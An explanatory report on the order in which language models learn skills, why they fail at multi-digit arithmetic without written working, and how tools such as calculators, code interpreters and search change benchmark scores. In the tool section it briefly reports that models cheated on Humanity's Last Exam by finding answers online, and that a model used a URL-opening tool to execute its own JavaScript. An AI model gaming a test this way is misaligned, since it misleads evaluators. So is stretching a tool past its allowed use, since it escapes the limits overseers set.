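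The other explanation is that models build skills out of components. A model can't reliably do two-step sums until it can do one-step sums, however profitable two-step sums might be. Liu and colleagues favour a version of this, and they looked for evidence of it inside the models. For each task they averaged a model's internal activity at the point where it was about to give a correct answer. This gives a list of numbers, v, known as a function vector. They measured how close two tasks are by

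K = exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart (σ sets how quickly). They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its learning curve from the curves of the other tasks, using these closeness values to weight them.

The predictions followed the real curves fairly well. The squared correlation averaged between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model, and the typical error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. When the predictions used only simple tasks, the squared correlation barely changed for some models, but the typical error grew by 13.5 points on average. So the simple tasks often predicted the shape of a composite task's curve but not its height. Composite tasks seem to share something that their components lack, and the ability to chain steps is an obvious candidate.

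The two explanations are compatible but differ in scope. The component account predicts the order in which a model learns a skill and its parts, but it cannot predict whether a model will learn anatomy before subtraction. The profit account applies to any pair of skills, provided one can estimate the value of each.

Two experiments that changed the training suggest that a model's training text and its existing skills both matter. Li and colleagues compared LittleLearner with a model of the same size trained on unfiltered text. Enlarging LittleLearner from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters substantially improved its elementary mathematics but had essentially no effect on its performance on eighth-grade problems. Further training with harder problems didn't close the gap either. The profit account predicts this, since a skill that never helps to predict the training text has no benefit. At the smallest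 size, LittleLearner outperformed the unfiltered model at elementary mathematics. The researchers' explanation is that it didn't have to use its limited capacity for algebra and calculus.

In the other experiment, *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained a small model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before about 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text. On 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues, the model reached 80% average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than a model without the logic training. Both models were trained on the same web text, so each skill was equally useful for predicting it, yet the model with logic training learned faster. An equal amount of practice at sorting and similar procedures gave no such benefit by the end of training. The experiment doesn't show whether the logic training changed the order in which the skills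 appeared.

### Whether skills appear suddenly

"Emergence" suggests that abilities appear suddenly, and researchers disagree about how often they do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their examples, accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply, which would make such abilities very hard to predict from small models.

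Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps are artefacts of the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model must get every token right. If its accuracy on each token is p, and errors are independent, it scores p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

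Accuracy per token improves steadily along the top row, but from the bottom row alone, the model seems to go abruptly from doing almost nothing to doing the task. A scoring rule that gives partial credit would show gradual progress.

This is a strong argument against treating every jump as a change in how the model works. The jumps still matter, because users care about whole answers, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The argument also can't explain a sudden change in the prediction penalty, which already gives partial credit. Liu and colleagues cite two studies that found such changes. A 2023 study found sudden drops in the penalty as models learned syntax. A 2025 study found that breakthroughs are common during training but that averaging over all tokens hides them.

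In mathematics, by contrast, Mishra and colleagues found that most skills improved smoothly. But each of their standards covers many types of problem, which a model might master one at a time. Many small jumps would then look like a smooth curve, as in the quantization model. Probably some narrow skills do appear suddenly, while scores on anything as broad as a school subject usually rise gradually unless the scoring rule is very strict.

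Skills that improve gradually can still be ranked by when they pass 80% accuracy, but the scoring rule can affect the order. Under exact matching, a model with 90% accuracy per token gets 90% of one-token answers right but only 66% of four-token answers. All 91 tasks in the study by Liu and colleagues used exact matching, so some may have ranked late just because their answers are longer.

### Arithmetic and the other subjects

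Models appear to learn skills within mathematics in a human-like order, yet GPT-3 did better at college medicine than at elementary mathematics. These findings are consistent, given why schools teach things in the order they do.

Schools mostly teach arithmetic in an order that follows the structure of the subject. Long division uses subtraction and multiplication, and adding fractions uses multiplication too. Later problems also tend to have more steps, and so more chances for error. These constraints apply to models as much as to children. A model's learning order matches the school order less closely where the school order has some other basis or where the model can avoid the steps. For example, a model can memorise the answers to small exponent problems instead of multiplying.

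Skills in one subject usually don't depend in this way on skills in another. Children learn arithmetic years before anatomy because of their age, the school timetable and university admission requirements, not because anatomy depends on arithmetic. A model's training text mixes all subjects from the start, so the model can learn which organ produces insulin before it learns to add fractions. The profit account suggests that this will happen if medical facts appear often in the text.

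Li and colleagues' comparison supports this. The model they trained on unfiltered text answered science questions from the quiz show Jeopardy! about equally well whether or not the content belonged to the elementary curriculum, but its accuracy in mathematics fell in the higher grades. LittleLearner, which was trained only on elementary material, did much worse on the advanced science questions. So a model's accuracy on factual questions depended much more on whether the topic was in its training text than on the level at which schools teach it.

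Liu and colleagues' findings fit this explanation, since simple world knowledge appeared before multistep arithmetic. However, the facts they tested were capitals and currencies, and none of these studies compared medicine with elementary mathematics across a model's checkpoints. The explanation is therefore still only a plausible inference about GPT-3. It also implies that two things help predict which of two subjects a model will learn first: how many steps the questions take and how often the training text covers the material.

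### From small models to frontier ones

The largest model in these checkpoint studies has 13 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026. The order in which models acquire skills becomes less similar as the difference in their size grows, with similarity falling from 0.88 among the larger models to 0.72 between them and the smallest. Whether it would keep falling at much larger sizes is unknown.

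The tasks are also too easy to show much about the order in which a frontier model learns skills, because it would probably score above 80% on most of them very early in training. Knowing that small models learn to copy words before they learn to add numbers doesn't help predict whether a much stronger model will learn to design experiments before it learns to check proofs.

Training after pretraining can also change a model's skills. Mishra and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, a short stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Most of Amber's mathematical skills improved, while many of OLMo 2's stayed the same or got worse. Developers of frontier models put far more effort into these later stages, often using reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which could easily change the order of skills that pretraining produced.

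A direct test would need checkpoints from a frontier model, and the leading developers don't publish them. Comparing successive releases is a poor substitute because the models' size, data, later training and available tools usually all change at once, and any of these might explain a new ability.

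## Why calculation fails when a model must answer at once

Language models learn multistep arithmetic late in training, and even a fully trained model often gets it wrong when it must answer without intermediate steps. It can then do only a fixed amount of computation before writing the first digit of the answer, which can depend on every digit in the problem.

### One pass for each token

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and Qwen3-4B has 36. The model holds a long list of numbers for each token in the text so far, and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token's list to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

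A language model uses the same number of layers in each pass for 2 + 2 as for 99 × 55. If each digit is a token, the model makes four passes through those layers to write a four-digit answer, but it must produce the first digit on the first pass. If finding that digit takes more consecutive steps than one pass allows, the model can't calculate it in time unless it has learned a shortcut that does some of the steps in parallel.

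### The first digit can depend on the last

The table works out 99 × 55 by hand. Each column collects the products of digits that belong to the same place.

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 × 5 = 45 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 4 |
| Tens | 9 × 5 + 9 × 5 = 90 | 4 | 94 | 4 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 9 × 5 = 45 | 9 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Thousands | none | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

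The answer to 99 × 55 is 5,445, and three columns carry into the next. A person works down the table and writes the thousands digit last, but a model writes it first. The hundreds column totals 45 without its carry, which would make the first digit 4. The model therefore has to determine, before it writes anything, that the tens column will carry at least 5. An estimate is enough to get the first digit here, because 99 × 55 is slightly less than 100 × 55 = 5,500.

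The next two digits need more precision. For the hundreds digit, the model must have the carry from the tens exactly right, at 9, and for the tens digit it needs the exact carry from the units, which is 4. The digits it has already written are little help, because it writes from left to right and each carry comes from digits further right. The last digit is the easiest, since it depends only on 9 × 5.

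For some products, an estimate won't give the first digit. To get 67 × 75 = 5025, we add 42 hundreds (6 × 7), 79 tens (6 × 5 + 7 × 7) and 35 units (7 × 5). The units carry 3, which raises the tens to 82, and the tens then carry 8, which raises the hundreds to 50. Without the 3 from the units, the tens would carry only 7, the hundreds would reach 49, and the answer would start with 4.

Models seem to work out more than the digit they are about to write. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied additions and subtractions with answers up to 99 in Google's Gemma4-12B. They found a part of the model's internal state that encodes the answer but has almost no effect on the digit the model is currently writing. When they replaced that part with the one for another number with the same first digit, such as 57 in place of 52, the first digit stayed the same,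 and in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to match the new number. The model had evidently computed both digits before it wrote either. These results don't show whether the same is true of a six-digit product.

### Digits that share a token

Qwen and Gemma models give each digit its own token. GPT-4o and GPT-5 group digits in threes from the left and put any one or two left over in a shorter token. They split 5445 into "544" and "5", so they must predict the first three digits at once. Grouping also hides place value. Long multiplication finds 99 × 55 by adding 495 and 4950. Both numbers start with the token "495", but it is worth ten times as much in the second.

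In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found traces of this grouping in models' mistakes. They asked leading 2025 models to add two numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. Misaligning the two numbers was a common mistake. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted one number by three places, while Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one. Claude's token counts suggest that it also groups digits in threes.

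Grouping digits may still help more than it hurts. Models with single-digit tokens made more alignment mistakes overall, so the problem may be mixing tokens of different lengths.

### How models represent numbers

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, examined the internal activity of GPT-2-XL after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. Much of this activity was periodic, repeating at regular intervals along the number line. A feature with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a feature with period 10 depends only on the last digit.

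The model used one route for the rough size of the answer and another for its exact digits. On 15 + 93, some parts of the model favoured numbers close to 108, while others favoured even numbers or numbers ending in 8. If the first route narrows the answer to between 104 and 112, and the second to numbers ending in 8, only 108 fits both.

Zhou and colleagues tested this account by removing each kind of feature from each part of the layers.

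| Features removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7 |
| Rough size, from the MLPs | 35.9 |
| Rough size, from attention | 99.1 |
| Exact digits, from the MLPs | 98.1 |
| Exact digits, from attention | 78.4 |

The model's mistakes also fit this account. Without the rough-size features in its MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the exact-digit features in attention, it was off by less than 6.

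Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a fuller description from three larger models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number a roughly as a point on a helix:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

The cosine and sine terms appear once for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix that maps the helix into the model's internal state. The first term gives the number's size, and the others give its position within each of the four repeating cycles.

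To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On the dial with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Their sum is 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. In GPT-J, attention in layers 9–14 brings the two numbers together, the MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the central step, which combines the angles, so that step is still a hypothesis.

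The helix also explains addition better than it explains other tasks. Compared with a general-purpose summary of the model's state that had the same number of dimensions, the helix preserved more of what the model needed for addition, but less of what it needed to multiply by 1.5.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2024 study, shows that periodic patterns are weak evidence on their own. The same periods appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. An older type of network, the LSTM, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a simple classifier could not recover a number's last digit from the LSTM. The classifier did work on language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, so their periodic features do contain usable information.

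Models vary in how much they rely on those features. Juan and colleagues tested how far the most periodic directions in a model's state could control its answer. These directions recovered 84% of the effect of the full set in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

A model can also represent the inputs well and still get the answer wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) examined a small Llama model with further training in arithmetic. The last digit of each input number was easy to read from the model's internal state, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. The paper also cites work by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread over many neurons instead of one general method. The two-route account describes well how some models add small numbers, but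 it is much less certain for multiplication and for newer models.

### Familiar numbers

Accuracy also depends on which numbers a problem contains. A 2022 study by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that models do better at arithmetic with numbers that occur more often in their training text. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), who cite the study in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, conclude that a model reproduces memorised sequences and has not mastered the operation.

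The correlation doesn't justify a conclusion that strong. Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to calculate with by any method. Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-2-XL approached its answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30 its best guess was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer, which looks more like calculation than recall.

An experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that a model needs to see numbers in meaningful contexts, as well as often, to form useful representations of them. They replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the frequencies the same. The periodic patterns survived, but the classifier could no longer tell which numbers shared a last digit.

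### Addition fails at the carries

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Most of the wrong digits were off by one, as though the model had added the column correctly but used the wrong carry.

The explanation uses a quantity called the carry potential, Φ. For any column, Φ is the digit total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the digit total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. The carry into the column is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so for the hundreds column Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

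In their account, the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds down. The noise does no harm at 1.51. It matters a great deal near a whole number, because 0.99 means no carry and 1.00 means a carry of one. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and σ is the size of the noise, the chance of a mistake is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Wen and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.05. The formula then gives an error rate of about 34% at Φ = 1.02, 2% at 1.10 and practically zero at 1.50. Real error rates followed this curve fairly well (R² = 0.80).

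Reading the column total and the carry separately out of the model's internal state gives further evidence that the carry is the weak part. Digits rebuilt from the two readings were right 86.7% of the time. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column total raised it only to 90.5%.

Bie and colleagues found the same weakness in much larger models. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were wrong carries in borderline columns, where it carried from a total of 9 or failed to carry from a total of 10. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 75-digit addition has about 15 of them. If its mistakes are independent, a model that gets 99% of borderline columns right will complete only 86% of such additions without a carry mistake. This calculation closely matched the results of several of the tested models, though some were more accurate than it predicts at the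 right-hand end of the number.

### Multiplication fails differently

In 2020, GPT-3 answered 29.2% of two-digit multiplications correctly. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five much smaller recent models on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one to three digits by four. Nearly half were two digits by two. The prompt was the problem followed by an equals sign, and the models had to answer without any working. Gemma 4 E2B, one of the two weakest overall, solved 40% of the two-digit problems.

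| Model | Accuracy (%) | Wrong tens digits with the right parity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0 | 45.2 |

Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 4.4 points higher than the larger 2B model from the same family. The gap is about eight standard errors, so it is not due to chance. Both models also scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an older model with special training in mathematics.

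Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were usually close, missing by 1.1% on average, which suggests that it could estimate the rough size of the answer. An error that small would not matter on a multiple-choice question with widely spaced options, but the answer scores zero if the test requires an exact match.

The last column of the table shows how often a wrong tens digit had the same parity as the right one (both odd or both even). Four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity, so random mistakes would match about 44% of the time. Qwen3.5-2B's matched 92.7% of the time, across 3,542 wrong tens digits. If the right answer were 5445, the model would be far more likely to write 5425 or 5465 than 5435 or 5455. The 89.8% match for units digits is much weaker evidence, because the model's bias towards even final digits would have produced 79.1% anyway.

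A digit is determined by its parity and its remainder after division by 5. A model that keeps the parity but loses the remainder will make this kind of mistake, which could explain the result. Bolton and colleagues connect this to the periodic features found in earlier work, which is plausible but incomplete. The tens digit of 5445 is even although the number is odd, so a feature for whether the whole number is even can't explain the pattern. The model would need a separate parity signal for the tens digit, or a feature with period 20. Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models, and the Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern, so it may be specific to Qwen.

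The carry-boundary account of addition did not transfer to two-digit multiplication, where the best-fitting version of the curve predicted Qwen3.5-2B's errors worse than a flat line would. One likely reason is that carries in multiplication are larger and vary more. When a model adds three numbers, a carry can only be 0, 1 or 2, but in 99 × 99 the units column carries 8 and the tens column carries 17.

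Carries still matter in multiplication. Accuracy fell as more columns had a carry, except among the longest problems, where too few were carry-free for a useful comparison. As in addition, many wrong digits were off by one: 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column, though only the largest problems have digits in those columns.

### What written working adds

Besides storing intermediate results, written working gives the model more passes through its layers. A result computed in the upper layers can't return to the lower layers in the same pass. Once the model has written the result down, the lower layers can use it in the next pass.

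A model that writes out its steps also does not have to work out the leading digit first. Ben Slama and Armetta designed a format for training a model to multiply from right to left and write out every carry. For 5847 × 2, the model first writes that 7 × 2 = 14, so the digit is 4 and the carry is 1. It then writes that 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 and continues through the remaining digits. By the time it writes the answer, 11694, it has already worked out every digit.

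William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal described the benefit of written steps mathematically in 2024. Under idealised assumptions, a transformer that answers at once can solve only the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can, however long the input. If the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input, the transformer can also simulate any finite-state machine, a simple device that reads symbols one by one and updates its state. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the length of the input, it can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

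This theorem still allows a model to multiply in a direct answer. Large enough fixed-depth circuits can multiply whole numbers, and Bie and colleagues note that current designs could in principle do basic arithmetic exactly. Training evidently doesn't find such a solution, or finds one that works only for small numbers. Writing out the steps lets the model use a much simpler method.

Each written step still has to be small enough for the model to do in one go. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained six-layer models to write their working in a fixed format. For 983 × 43, one model split the numbers into 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3 and got all six partial products right. It then had to add them in a single step:

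36000 + 2700 + 3200 + 240 + 120 + 9

In one multiplication, the model wrote 43992 as the final sum, but the right answer is 42269. Kasliwal reports that the multiplications he examined failed mainly at this final sum. At that stage of training, the model correctly answered 93% of additions with numbers of up to three digits, but only 11% of multiplications.

In division, accuracy depends heavily on the choice of steps. The model scored 4% on a small test when the format required it to guess large multiples of the divisor, and 56% on the same test when it used ordinary long division, one digit at a time. On a larger test, it solved 87% of problems with a single-digit divisor.

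Kasliwal suggests that adding the partial products in pairs would fix multiplication, but he didn't test this. Adding in pairs might not be enough, because the first pair, 36000 + 2700, includes a five-digit number, and the model got none of 486 four-digit additions right. The software also picked each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which probably caused some of the mistakes.

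### How large a multiplication models can do unaided

When models must answer directly, the limit for multiplication is around four digits. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones. The paper's own test uses four-digit numbers.

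Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, found a similar limit using a measure they call arithmetic load, the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16. Accuracy fell steeply as the load grew and was often close to zero above 100, which is the load of two five-digit numbers without zeros. Models read the numbers correctly over 99% of the time in text, images and audio, so most failures were in the calculation.

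*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a higher limit, presumably because its models could write out their steps. Frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to 8-digit multiplication, and every model failed at 15 digits. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit multiplications, which is 64 for 8 digits and 225 for 15. If a model did each of these and its share of the adding correctly 99% of the time, it would get 53% of 8-digit problems and 10% of 15-digit problems right. To get 99% of 8-digit problems right, it would need to do each step correctly 99.98% of the time.

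Addition gets harder more slowly, because the number of columns grows only in proportion to the number of digits. Even so, most of the models Bie and colleagues tested made a noticeable number of mistakes on 20-digit sums. Their prompt asked for just the answer, though some were reasoning models, which can work through a problem before they reply.

Based on these results, readers can trust most models to multiply three-digit numbers without tools with about 90% accuracy. Frontier models in early 2026 could sometimes multiply eight-digit numbers, but far from reliably. All these tests predate the models released in autumn 2026, which may well do better.

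## Running the same test with direct answers, written working and tools

A model may get a word problem wrong because it makes an arithmetic mistake, lacks a fact or has to answer without working through the steps. An experimenter can find out how much each cause matters by giving the model the same questions several times, with a different kind of help each time.

### The experiment

Each condition in the table adds one kind of help to the condition above it.

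| Condition | What the model may do | What a higher score than in the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Give the answer at once | – |
| Written working | Write out steps first | The model had no room for the steps |
| Working and a calculator | Also send sums to a calculator | It was making arithmetic mistakes |
| Working, a calculator and search | Also look things up | It lacked facts |

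Suppose a model has to calculate how much heat it takes to warm 2.35 kg of water by 17.4 °C. The answer is 2.35 × 4,186 × 17.4, or about 171,200 joules, where 4,186 is the specific heat of water. If the model fails only because it has no room to write out the steps, it will get the answer right once it can. If it sets up the multiplication correctly but makes an arithmetic mistake, a calculator will fix it. If it uses the wrong specific heat, the calculator will return a precise but wrong answer, and the model needs to look the figure up.

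The model will get some questions wrong in every condition, often because it chose the wrong method. A web page may contain a fact, a formula or a full solution, so a correct answer with search doesn't show which of these the model needed. Putting a fact in the prompt is a cleaner way to test whether the model was missing it.

It is hard to make sure that a model answers directly. Asking a reasoning model for only the answer isn't enough, and the experimenter has to switch its reasoning off. Older models often wrote out their steps without being told to. *SCIBENCH* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on college science problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 9.6% to 12.2% and lowered Claude 2's from 14.9% to 13.9%. These effects may be small only because the models were already writing out their steps.

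Published comparisons often change two things at once. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the test report Anthropic published with the model) gives scores for two runs of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of subjects. One run allowed reasoning but no tools, and the other allowed tools but no reasoning, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of tools alone. On a test of reading scientific figures, the same model scored 54.9% with neither reasoning nor tools and 69.2% with both reasoning and a tool for cropping images, and either the reasoning or the tool could have produced most of the gain.

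Token budgets have to match too, because a model usually does better when it can write more. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% on Humanity's Last Exam at the lowest effort setting, 55.4% at the second highest and 54.7% at the highest. The 12.4-point rise between the first two scores is larger than any gain from tools reported below for the same exam. A fair comparison therefore uses the same effort setting and the same total number of tokens, including those in the tools' replies.

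### Repeated runs and paired scores

Software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Repeating the test reduces this noise but doesn't make up for having few questions, since four runs on 49 problems still cover only 49 problems.

The standard error for two school subjects assumed that they shared no questions. Here every condition uses the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. For each question, let d be the share of runs the model got right with the calculator, minus the share it got right without. The gain is the average of d, and its standard error is

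SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of questions.

Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions once without a calculator and once with one. The calculator turns 30 wrong answers into right ones and 10 right answers into wrong ones, which raises the score from 60% to 70%. The standard error of the gain is 3.1 percentage points. The formula for separate sets of questions would give 4.7 points and make the result look much less certain. Reading the 10 newly wrong answers may also reveal errors the tool caused.

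### How a tool call works

The software around the model handles tool calls in a loop:

1. The software puts the question in the prompt with a description of the tool, including the format for requests.
2. The model writes a request. For the cost of 37 boxes of 48 pens at $1.15 each, it might be "37\*48\*1.15".
3. The software recognises the request, pauses the model and sends the expression to the calculator.
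4. The calculator returns 2042.4, and the software adds this to the text the model can read.
5. The model continues from the longer text. It may send another request or write the answer, $2,042.40.

Besides choosing the calculation, the model has to decide to use the tool, copy the numbers correctly and work out what the result means.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a more elaborate setup for testing research-level mathematics. The model can run Python programs and use libraries for algebra, number theory and networks, but each call may take at most 30 seconds. It must submit its final answer through a separate tool, not through Python. A model could therefore score nothing on a problem because its program was too slow, or because it worked out the right answer but never submitted it.

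### Calculators, code interpreters and search

A calculator evaluates an expression that the model has already chosen, so a gain from a calculator is good evidence of arithmetic mistakes.

A code interpreter can also remove the need for some of the reasoning that a problem requires by hand. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, an evaluation that Grok's developer xAI paid for, gives an example from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many ordered triples of positive integers a, b and c, none larger than 3⁶, make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷. No model had solved it by hand when Epoch AI wrote, but a short Python script makes it easy. There are about 387 million triples, and a program can count the right ones by grouping the 729 possible cubes by their remainders when divided by 3⁷. Solving the problem by hand takes an argument about those remainders, and the interpreter makes most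 of that argument unnecessary. A higher score with Python therefore doesn't show that the model's only weakness was arithmetic.

Search gives a model facts, and sometimes the test answers themselves. According to the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam. It also had another model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had found it on such a site. Anthropic had earlier lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after better checks found three more cases of cheating (Anthropic, 2026).

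A tool can fit more than one category. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for opening any web address could also use it to run code, by sending its own JavaScript to public websites that would execute it. Anthropic now allows the model to open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Wolfram Alpha, an older service that some models can call, was designed both to do symbolic mathematics and to look up facts in large databases.

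### A formula for the score

A simple formula shows how a calculator could reverse the order of two subjects. Suppose a problem takes k operations, and the model does each one correctly with probability p. Then

score = P(right set-up) × pᵏ

where a right set-up means choosing the correct quantities, formula and steps. A perfect calculator makes p equal to 1, which leaves only the probability of a right set-up.

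The table applies this to two invented subjects, with p = 0.95 in both.

| Subject | P(right set-up) | Operations | Score without a calculator | Score with a perfect calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 0.90 | 8 | 0.90 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 60% | 90% |
| Physics | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 67% | 70% |

The model appears to be better at physics than at elementary mathematics when it has no calculator, but it scores 20 points higher on elementary mathematics when it has one. It was always more likely to set up an elementary problem correctly, but without the calculator it could make a mistake in any of the eight operations.

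A small improvement in arithmetic could end a reversal like this one without the model learning anything new about either subject. In this example, the two scores are equal when p is about 0.965. Above that, elementary mathematics scores higher even without a calculator. At p = 0.99, it scores 83% and physics scores 69%.

The formula makes several assumptions:

- Errors are independent, and every operation is equally hard. Suppose half the elementary problems have easy numbers that the model never gets wrong, and in the other half p = 0.90. The average is still 0.95, but the score rises from 60% to 64%.
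- One wrong operation always spoils the answer.
- The questions are free response. With four options, a model that makes a mistake may still guess correctly, or notice that its result isn't among the options and try again.
- The model uses the tool whenever it should and never makes a mistake with it.
- Access to the tool doesn't change the set-up. This is reasonable for a calculator but often false for a code interpreter.

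The assumption of flawless tool use matters most in subjects with little arithmetic. Suppose the model uses the calculator correctly on only 90% of problems and gets the rest wrong. The elementary mathematics score still rises from 60% to 81%, but the physics score falls from 67% to 63%.

Experimenters can use real scores to estimate the terms of the formula. The score with a calculator estimates the probability of a correct set-up, and dividing the score with written working by it estimates pᵏ. If a model scores 60% with written working and 90% with a calculator, arithmetic errors spoil about a third of the problems it sets up correctly. This method only works if the model uses the calculator reliably, which experimenters should check by reading transcripts.

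### Early experiments with tools

In 2022, researchers at Google tested their model PaLM on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and used a calculator to recompute the equations in its written working. The model had already chosen its steps, so the calculator could only correct arithmetic. In program-aided language models (PAL), introduced the same year, the model wrote its working as a Python program, and an interpreter ran it. In 2023, Meta introduced Toolformer, a model trained to insert requests to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its own text.

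Running code was far from enough to solve harder science problems. Wang and colleagues collected 789 problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics from ten college textbooks. Each answer is a single number, so models can't guess from a list of options. The best score on the problems without images was 43.2%, from a combination of written working and external tools. GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.0% without worked examples or tools. The two scores may come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of tools.

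One of their examples shows why. It asks how much energy a body at 298 K radiates at a wavelength of 450 nm compared with 700 nm. The correct ratio is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. With written working, GPT-4 chose the right formula but made an arithmetic error and answered 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶. With Python, it put one wavelength in the wrong place in the formula, and the program returned 3.95 × 10³³. That answer implies that an object at room temperature gives off vastly more blue light than red, which is clearly wrong. Across the whole test, Wang and colleagues found that prompts to use tools could weaken other skills and no prompting method was clearly the best.

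For *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023), Davis and Aaronson wrote 105 new problems and tested GPT-4 on them that summer. On 32 problems with numerical answers, mostly at the level of high school or first-year college science, GPT-4 scored 8.25 with Wolfram Alpha and 10 with Code Interpreter. They judged that either tool made GPT-4 much stronger but warned that their tests were too small for firm conclusions. The difference between 8.25 and 10 is too small to show which tool is better.

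GPT-4's performance was also uneven when it had both tools. It correctly found the probability that a random 100 × 100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible modulo 2 (about 0.289). But it also said that two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan could not live 100 miles apart. They could, because the lake is more than 300 miles long, a fact that a calculator doesn't supply.

### Paired scores for recent models

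The table lists scores with and without tools for models released in 2025 and 2026. The last column divides the gain from tools by the error rate without them, so a model that goes from 60% to 70% has removed a quarter of its errors.

| Test | Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18% |
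| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 13% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 16% |
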